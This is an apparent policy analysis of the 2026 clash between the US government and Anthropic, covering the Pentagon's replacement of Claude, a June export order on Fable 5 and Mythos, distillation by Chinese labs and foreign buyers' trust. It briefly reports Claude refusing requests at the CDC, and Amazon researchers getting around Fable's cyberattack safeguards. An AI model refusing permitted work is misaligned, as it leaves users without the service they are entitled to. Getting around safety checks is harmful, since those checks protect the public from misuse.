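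I put little weight on the extra month, though. The later period includes several weeks before the ultimatum, and a difference of one point is small. More importantly, Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar answers because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and if one of them is ahead of the best open model, China is closer than Epoch's figure suggests.

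In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. The comparison is a useful baseline from before the restrictions, but it measures the gap in performance rather than in months, so it is hard to combine with Epoch's figures. The department also promotes American AI abroad, so it had some stake in the result.

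Two Chinese releases since then show how quickly an estimate of the American lead goes out of date. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, according to the investor Tunguz. By the next day, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot must have been training a model of that size long before June, so its release about two weeks after the export order ended is weak evidence that the two events are connected.

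Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on October 23, and Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later. The best open models were still some months behind the best American ones, as they had been in January.

### Why the record can't settle the cause

Anthropic's growth doesn't show that the restrictions did no harm. Rao predicted that the company would earn billions less than it otherwise would have, not that its revenue would fall. Anthropic could have lost 10% of its third-quarter sales to the restrictions and still have reported $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its accounts wouldn't show that it would have earned almost $19 billion without them.

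Rao's forecast also depended on the government's actions staying in force. Judge Lin's injunction suspended the harshest of them within a month, so neither that forecast nor Axios's $60 billion figure was really tested.

Demand for AI was rising everywhere in 2026, and Anthropic was selling better models at lower prices. Together, these could explain its growth even if the dispute contributed nothing. The publicity in March may also have brought in customers. If it did, the restrictions helped Anthropic in a way that partly hid the harm they caused it.

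Measuring the effect of the restrictions would require comparing Anthropic's growth with what it would have been in the same year without them. Economists usually approximate this with a similar company that wasn't restricted, but there isn't a good one here. OpenAI is the closest match, but it took over some of Anthropic's military work. If OpenAI grew more slowly than Anthropic, that could mean the restrictions were harmless, or that Anthropic had the better product for businesses. If OpenAI grew faster, some of its growth might have come from business that Anthropic lost.

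The national lead is even harder to trace to one decision. Even if the restrictions had delayed Anthropic's next model by a month and no American rival had filled the gap, the effect would be too small to detect, because estimates of the lead based on public and private benchmarks differ by about four months.

The evidence is still good enough to reject the strongest version of the critics' prediction, at least for 2026. Investors did not abandon Anthropic, and it kept releasing models near the frontier. The restrictions could still cause a smaller loss, or one that builds up over several years as executives at other companies become more cautious.

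### Chips and copied answers

Other factors also affected the gap during this period, and some probably mattered much more than a procurement dispute. The most important is access to chips. Tunguz compared open and closed models using the votes of people who compare chatbots' answers, and found the two groups about level for nearly a year after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. The closed models pulled ahead in 2026, which Tunguz attributes to better designs and the first models trained on Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips at the time. American export controls kept the best Blackwell chips out of China.

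People in Chinese AI have described the same constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. He explained that Alibaba needed most of its computing power to serve customers, while American companies could devote a great deal of theirs to research. Both men had a reason to emphasize the shortage, since it excuses being behind, but their explanation fits Anthropic's spending. Anthropic has committed $895 billion, mostly to computing power, so it clearly thinks that computing power decides who leads.

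Washington was also changing its chip policy in the same months. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell, to approved customers in China. If large numbers reached Chinese laboratories, they could easily affect the gap more than anything that happened to Anthropic's contracts, because the effect would extend to every Chinese developer and last as long as the chips did. That makes it hard to blame the Pentagon for a strong Chinese release in late 2026, or to treat a smaller gap next year as evidence that its critics were right.

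Money matters in the longer run. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that the future of open models is "more of an economics question rather than an ability one", because revenue pays for further investment. Lambert also expects closed laboratories to gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. On this view, a boycott that took away a third of Anthropic's customers would have reduced both its revenue and the user feedback available for training, but losing one Pentagon contract would hardly affect either.

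Distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, counteracts the chip controls by letting a laboratory with fewer chips reach an existing level of ability at lower cost. On February 23, 2026, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and favors tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in making the copying look important, but it also has the best view of what happened on its own servers.

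It is unclear how much this narrows the gap. A laboratory can't distill a model before its release, so distillation alone tends to leave it a few months behind. But a model that is a few months behind may be good enough for some purposes. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

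Copying also reduces how much China gains when Anthropic is harmed. If the restrictions had made Claude worse, the Chinese laboratories that learn from its answers would have had worse answers to learn from, which would have set them back somewhat too.

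## What the US military lost and gained by removing Claude

Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on February 24 that the Pentagon had many other vendors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Three weeks later, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon then replaced its leading AI supplier during a war, which is a fairly demanding test of whether it could change suppliers. Most of the public information about how well the change went comes from the officials who ordered it.

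### What Claude did in early 2026

Anthropic got its head start on classified networks partly because of Amazon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a 2013 partnership between Amazon and American intelligence agencies made it possible to put secret material in Amazon's cloud.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than like an agent that acts on its own. She said Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

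One of those places was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Maven used many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of linked steps) built with Claude. Prompts that work well with one model can work badly with another, so replacing Claude in Maven probably meant rewriting and retesting many of these prompts.

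Claude's main task in the war with Iran was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarize them and find patterns faster than an analyst could, according to a person familiar with the work cited in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told the network that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. But his figures describe the whole operation, and Claude's share isn't public.

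They also measure speed, not accuracy. In June, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part in an American strike on a school in Minab, which Amnesty International said killed 156 people. Press reports said the military also used Claude in the January operation that captured Maduro, but they didn't establish what it contributed.

### Seven months of changing deadlines

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, formally ordered Claude's removal in a memorandum that CBS News dated March 6. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, and required contractors to stop using Claude on Pentagon work. Davies could grant exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).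 The Pentagon evidently thought Claude might have no substitute for some work. It has not said how many exemptions Davies granted.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how the deadline then moved. The last row comes from a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

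| Order | Who had to comply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | The Pentagon | August 27 |
| Davies's first memorandum, March 6 | The Pentagon and its contractors | September 2 |
| Davies's second memorandum, April 2 | The Pentagon and its contractors | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory notice, July 9 | The laboratory's contractors | September 1 |
| Air Force update, about mid-August | Air Force contractors | None for the time being |

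The April memorandum repeated the March one almost word for word, but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had suspended one of the two designations a week earlier, so the Pentagon may have reissued the order for legal reasons. If so, the extra 27 days are poor evidence that engineers were struggling. Some of the delay was ordinary bureaucracy. The Air Force, for example, took until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

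In mid-July the Air Force sent a letter to many of the largest military contractors, giving them until September 1 to remove Anthropic's products from all their software for weapons and control systems. If they failed, they risked losing all their business with the Pentagon. About a month later the Air Force told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. It warned that the guidance could change again depending on the court cases.

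The Times saw this reversal as a sign that Hegseth was having difficulty punishing Anthropic without handicapping the military. The Air Force may also have been waiting for the judges, since Lin's final ruling was due. A Pentagon official called the reprieve temporary and the order to remove Claude absolute. Whatever the reason, contractors that had obeyed promptly had done expensive work that the Air Force then said could wait. Breaking Defense noted that even finding Claude was difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know which ones rely on Anthropic.

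The Pentagon's own systems moved faster, though its progress figures are hard to reconcile. Emil Michael said in August that the department had deleted over 90% of Anthropic's software, according to Harici. In mid-August, officials told the Times that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude Gov now had another model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 10 Michael put the figure for classified systems at about 90%. The officials were probably counting different things, and it is hard to tell from a percentage of systems whether the hardest ones came last.

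Michael also said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". Since Stanley had expected to need more than a month just to begin, Maven probably switched between late April and midsummer. On October 5, ten days after the appeals court upheld the exclusion, the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had stopped using all Anthropic products, including in Maven.

### What the switch cost

The Pentagon has not published what it cost to replace Claude, how many hours the work took, or how the new models compare with Claude on classified work. No public report describes an operation that failed because Claude was gone, but this is weak evidence that none did, since the military would have good reasons to keep such a failure secret.

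The military almost certainly lost something by removing Claude. The district court found that before the military used any new version of Claude, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested its security and evaluated its answers. The replacements presumably went through similar tests, which would have taken staff away from other work during a war. Government customers had also been satisfied with Claude. According to the court's undisputed facts, they had given Anthropic only positive feedback about its performance outside the contract talks. The court did record that Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

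Michael said the transition had "been great". He reported that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. He wrote the memorandum justifying the exclusion, so he was unlikely to criticize the transition. Users were also probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude, because they could not try the several better models Anthropic released after February on Maven.

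An unnamed official gave Vincent a less flattering account, saying that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the government's software for the difference. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform wouldn't let the official build agents or use the model inside an email inbox. Putting Claude on that platform with the same limits would have solved little.

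The best evidence that Claude was hard to replace comes from cyber operations. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using it within two weeks despite the designation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials told the Times that the agency used it to test the military's own networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One former senior official said giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

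The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's technology where losing it would have hurt most. Officials called this use "experimental". It is unclear from public reports whether it had ended by October or the statement to the BBC left it out. The exception weakens the claim that the military could replace everything Anthropic offered, but it also limited the damage from the exclusion.

### The replacement agreements

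On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, which DW described as a startup making open-source AI. Only some of these companies offer a replacement for Claude. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, reported that Amazon and Microsoft were providing infrastructure. The frontier developers among the eight were OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI, all of which already had Pentagon contracts in 2025.

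It is hard to say what limits these companies obtained. The Pentagon's announcement allowed "lawful operational use", while Curry quoted the broader phrase "any lawful use". In a July 2 letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse. Warren is a Democrat who opposes the war with Iran, but nothing public contradicts her complaint. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's prohibitions go beyond the law.

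The clearer gain is that the military no longer depends on one company. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely solely on one model, because the leader in AI changes every month or even every week. If Google's next model disappoints, officers can now use OpenAI's, and a supplier that threatens to leave has less bargaining power. The military also seems to adopt new models faster than before. An official told the Times that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, sooner than the 30 days in Hegseth's January strategy.

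But the Pentagon could have added suppliers without removing Claude. Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", and xAI had agreed to supply classified systems the day before Hegseth met with Amodei. The dispute may have sped up the other agreements, which would be a benefit, but it left the military with three frontier developers instead of four.

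### What China's military was asking for

Removing Claude could weaken the United States against China if it slowed the American military while China's was speeding up. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), provides the best public evidence about the Chinese side. It examines more than 9,000 public notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the Chinese military invited companies to propose AI-related products or services.

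The researchers found the notices in a larger collection of procurement documents by searching for keywords and having a language model judge which ones concerned AI. The model also translated the notices into English. The researchers read a large subset themselves and checked the requests they analyzed against the Chinese originals. They focused on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies.

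The Chinese military has requested AI for almost every kind of operation, including tools to detect American ships and submarines, generate deepfakes, and predict political unrest from news and social media. One request described a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the tools would help commanders make decisions, partly because China's leaders distrust the judgment of their own officers.

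Most of the projects had small budgets, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign that the military was running many cheap experiments to learn what works. It was also looking beyond its traditional defense companies, although many notices required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest startups.

The notices are only requests, and they don't reveal whether any project succeeded or whether soldiers ever used the results. The study includes no classified documents. Outsiders can't easily check its quotations, because the notices are no longer online and the study leaves out citations to them because they are sensitive. The last notices also predate Hegseth's ultimatum by 14 months, so while the study can show that China was in a hurry, it can't show that China gained ground while the Pentagon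 was replacing Claude.

### Two lessons from China's urgency

Three days after the ban, the same three researchers argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) that better American models don't automatically give the United States a better military. Soldiers need training, and commanders need to trust the systems before they will use them consistently. Because the frontier companies know the technology best, the researchers said the Pentagon should hire their engineers and data scientists as well as buying licences. For this reason, the failure of the talks with Anthropic worried them, and they wanted partnerships instead of "dramatic public spats".

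The procurement notices support only the first part of this argument, that China is moving quickly. The rest depends on the researchers' knowledge of the American military, though the official who worked much faster at home described the kind of problem they had in mind. OpenAI and Google also have engineers, so the argument is a much stronger case against feuding with AI companies in public than against replacing one of them. In April, two of the researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, used the notices again in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which argued for tighter limits on China's access to American computing power. The notices support that conclusion more directly, since some of them were requests for American chips.

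A Pentagon supporter could accept everything in the study and reach the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. If Chinese companies deliver prototypes in under six months, the Pentagon can't spend months negotiating what each supplier will allow. Senior officials told the Times that Anthropic had started with 25 pages of restrictions, and that it took several contentious months to reduce them to two. One standard term for every supplier avoids that delay. TechSpot reported that defense officials also presented the May agreements as necessary to keep pace with geopolitical rivals. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, China is developing drone swarms that can identify targets and coordinate attacks, which is close to what one of Anthropic's limits prohibited.

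This is a good argument for settling the terms before the military comes to depend on a model, but a weaker one for removing a model it already uses. Anthropic's limit on surveillance concerned Americans, so it had little to do with fighting China. The limit on autonomous weapons could matter a lot in some future war, but in early 2026 the military was using Claude to read reports, and Claude had no connection to weapons. No public evidence shows that either limit stopped an operation, whereas removing Claude took seven months. If the Pentagon wanted a model for autonomous weapons, it could have bought one from another company and kept Claude for the reports.

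## The June 2026 export order and the trust of foreign customers

The export order took away models that some foreign customers had just started using. If sudden restrictions push foreign buyers toward Chinese AI, the effect should show up in the summer of 2026. Chinese models spread quickly that year, but they were already spreading before either dispute and cost much less than Claude, so any effect of the order is hard to find.

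### From launch to reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable went on general sale. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which trusted institutions use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software. According to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through the program.

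That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the day discussing the flaw without calling it a national security threat.

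Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, as News Times (2026) reported. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Customers could still use Claude through its older models.

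On June 26 a second letter let some trusted organizations use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), stops the reported technique over 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes Fable slightly less convenient for customers than before.

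Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) also presents the arrangement as provisional. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos to its foreign partners, so security teams in allied countries waited longer for it than some American teams did.

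### A letter instead of a rule

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A public rule often follows. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover nearly every foreigner in the world.

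The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using the second power to require licences for customers in every country.

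It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. When someone in Paris sends Claude a question, the model stays on its servers and sends back only the answer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacks that power now.

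The department could reply that a rival can distill a model from its answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States already exempt the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the order ended a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

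Members of Congress also objected to the procedure. A June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the law on emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and none was required. He also said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

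Washington has good reason to use a letter in an emergency, because a letter takes hours and a published rule can take months. For a foreign customer, though, a private letter is worse than a strict rule. A bank in Seoul can read a rule and work out which models it might lose. After the June letter, it could know only that Washington had withdrawn one model on a Friday evening and might withdraw another.

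### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick warned in his letter of an "unacceptable" risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. The government has published no evidence of such access, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their talks about the flaw.

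The general argument doesn't depend on that suspicion. Anthropic itself says Mythos finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a hostile intelligence service could gain the same abilities by getting past Fable's safeguards, keeping it out would be worth a few weeks of lost sales.

Anthropic replied that this flaw gave nobody such an ability. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software weaknesses, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If those tests were sound, the order denied China nothing it didn't already have, at least for this technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting its position. Anthropic also says that Commerce Department researchers tested its old and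 new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but said it should do so through a process set out in law. It warned that the standard behind the order would stop nearly every new model, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect.

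That admission also supports the government's case, since the government had more reason to fear the next flaw than the one Amazon found. But the same danger existed on July 1, when the government let Fable return. The order makes more sense as a way to force a quick repair and future cooperation than as a lasting barrier against Chinese spies, and it did produce the quick repair.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

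Before the order ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got access on June 26. Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported.

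OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and expected a general release within weeks. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it also objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". The arrangement may have been less voluntary than the company said, because OpenAI knew from the Anthropic letter two weeks earlier what the government could do to a company that refused. Kessler said in July that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal".

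The request makes it less likely that the export order was simply another attack on Anthropic. An official had said in mid-June that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI described as its strongest model yet for cybersecurity, came next. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was "no longer being singled out".

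This possibility lends more support to the critics' argument about foreign trust. While only Anthropic was affected, a nervous buyer could move to OpenAI. After June 26, an American supplier's good relations with the White House offered less protection. Still, OpenAI's customers faced much less disruption than Anthropic's, because they had to wait for a new model but did not lose one they had already built into their work.

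### What foreigners said about it

European politicians responded within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 French presidential election, called the order a "wake-up call". The British member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it became unavailable. All three wanted more "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under a country's own control.

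Analysts expected customers to spread their risk. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that "you can't rely on something that could be switched off", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research organization, thought the uncertainty gave open models "a big advantage". Paul Triolo, who had argued earlier that American chip controls spurred Chinese innovation, predicted that companies and governments would consider capable Chinese models. He also named France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as options. Buyers who stop relying on American models therefore don't have to choose Chinese ones, and a sale that goes to Mistral reduces the American market share but adds little to China's.

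Chinese commentators had been writing about trust since the Pentagon dispute. Much of the first reaction mocked Anthropic for having lobbied for tighter controls on Chinese companies, only to be called a security risk by its own government. Anthropic had also just accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. Several outlets replied that Anthropic had trained its models on other people's data without permission, and called the accusation "a thief crying thief", according to translations in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*.

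A column in the Chinese outlet Guancha used this to argue for open models. Anthropic claimed it had traced suspicious queries to individual researchers, so the column concluded that a company selling closed AI can watch its customers and punish them whenever it likes. ChinaTalk pointed out that Chinese developers who sell access online can watch their customers in much the same way, so the argument works only for a customer who runs the model on its own machines.

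Washington has long said that nobody should trust Chinese technology companies because Beijing can force them to help its spies. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, Chinese writers have turned this argument around, asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can demand it without conditions. The article notes that Beijing benefits from making American policy look chaotic, but it describes the contradiction as real.

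The Chinese alternative might not reassure a foreign customer, though. Many of the same commentators said China had settled years ago whether companies could limit the military's use of their products, because Chinese companies never pretended they could. In Taiwan, the defense analyst Pei-Shiue Hsieh took a view closer to the Pentagon's. He feared that China could gain an overwhelming advantage in autonomous weapons if American technology companies withdrew from defense work.

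Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.2 within days of the June export order and marketed it with the line "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose more than 30% on the Monday. Investors were reacting to a strong new model as well as to Anthropic's troubles, so the order alone doesn't explain the jump.

### What buyers did

Foreign customers who left because of the order are much harder to find. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defenses, which would have kept the business in the United States. The head of a Korean AI startup used the order to argue for more self-reliance, but South Korea had already started its state-backed competition to build Korean-language models, so that program can't be a response to the order. Philippe and Retailleau called for more domestic AI, as did Tom Tugendhat,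 a former British security minister, but none of them could commit public money. A government that decided in June to build its own model probably wouldn't have one by December, so it may be too early to judge this part of the prediction.

Some companies moved work to Chinese models. In August, Toronto-based Thomson Reuters announced a document-review model built from Alibaba's Qwen, for work it had previously given to Claude. Its technology chief said a smaller, specialized model could do the work at lower cost. Harvey, an American legal software company that had relied on closed American models, built a new model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, gives price, control over data and the freedom to adapt a model as the usual reasons for such moves. Control over data is at least related to trust, but a company could want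 it for reasons that have nothing to do with the export order.

The same article has the best spending figures, which come from customers of the payments company Ramp. In July, the first month after the order, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and the share paying OpenAI rose by about 0.2 points to 39.7%. The share paying for services that offer open and Chinese models reached 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January. Companies were mostly adding a cheaper supplier while continuing to pay Anthropic and OpenAI.

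But these figures cover American businesses, which had less to fear from a rule against foreigners. Losing Fable also did limited damage because it made up only 6% of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which companies sell AI text.) Most customers were using cheaper versions of Claude, which the order did not restrict.

### Chinese models before and after June

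OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to hundreds of models, publishes usage figures often enough to compare the weeks around the order. The shares in the table come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study on a personal website, and are grouped by developer. The other four Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week of June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Z.ai (GLM) | Four other Chinese developers |
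|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 13.9% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 11.6% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM ate Anthropic's share. Anthropic did lose about three points after the order. But the five Chinese developers together had 67.6% in the week of the order and 65.8% two weeks later, so GLM must have taken most of its new users from other Chinese models. (The zeros aren't quite right either. The study's own daily figures imply that an older GLM model had about 2% in early June.)

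Whether Anthropic's traffic rose or fell also depends on the starting week. Traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable's launch to 5.63 trillion in the last full week of June, but that was still more than the roughly 4.6 trillion of the week before the launch. Customers who came to try Fable apparently left, or at least used Claude less.

Over a longer period, use of Chinese models on OpenRouter has risen sharply. They overtook American models in weekly use in February 2026, according to *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026). Among American companies on the platform, their share averaged 4.5% in the first half of 2025. It has been at least 30% every week since February 8, 2026, Park reported in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token*. Those weeks of 30% or more began over two weeks before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum and four months before the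 export order.

The share may have risen further after June. Park, citing CNBC, put its highest week at 46% in an article about figures published on July 7. Later that month, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gave about 60%, citing Bloomberg. The two figures probably come from different counts, because eWeek also cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, when CNBC's record was still 46%. If they came from the same count, the jump would be the critics' best evidence. Any real increase would also include the users that Kimi K3 attracted after July 16.

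Downloads are even less useful for this purpose. Developers download open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones there in the summer of 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). They made up 41% of downloads in the year before Hugging Face's spring report (Hugging Face, 2026). Alibaba said in August that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026).

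Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. An automated system may copy the same model thousands of times and never use it for anything important, while a single copy on a hosting company's servers may answer millions of questions. Most downloads are also of models too small to replace Fable. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads ever made, and no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If a foreign bank had switched to GLM-5.2 in June because of the order, the download figures would barely have changed.

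### The effect of price

When the order arrived, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, about a fourteenth as much. Price per token overstates the saving, because some models use more tokens to do the same job. GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens on a task where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. If GLM costs a sixth as much per token, the task still costs a little under half as much. That saving is enough to persuade many companies to choose a Chinese model, whatever their view of the US government.

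Price also explains why American companies moved toward Chinese models at least as readily as others did. A licence requirement for foreign users would not have stopped American companies from using Claude if Anthropic had been able to tell the two groups apart. If fear of Washington were causing the move to Chinese models, foreign customers should have switched faster than American ones. Nobody has published a comparison of foreign and American customers before and after June, which would be a much better test than OpenRouter's totals.

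Low prices also make Chinese models look more successful than they are. Suppose they handle 60 million tokens at $1 per million and American models handle 30 million at $10. The Chinese models would then have twice the traffic but earn a fifth as much. DeepSeek had more OpenRouter traffic than Anthropic in every week of June, but its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was $70.7 million. Anthropic earned that much in about half a day in the second quarter. DeepSeek's revenue is low partly because it gives its models away, so other companies can run them without paying it.

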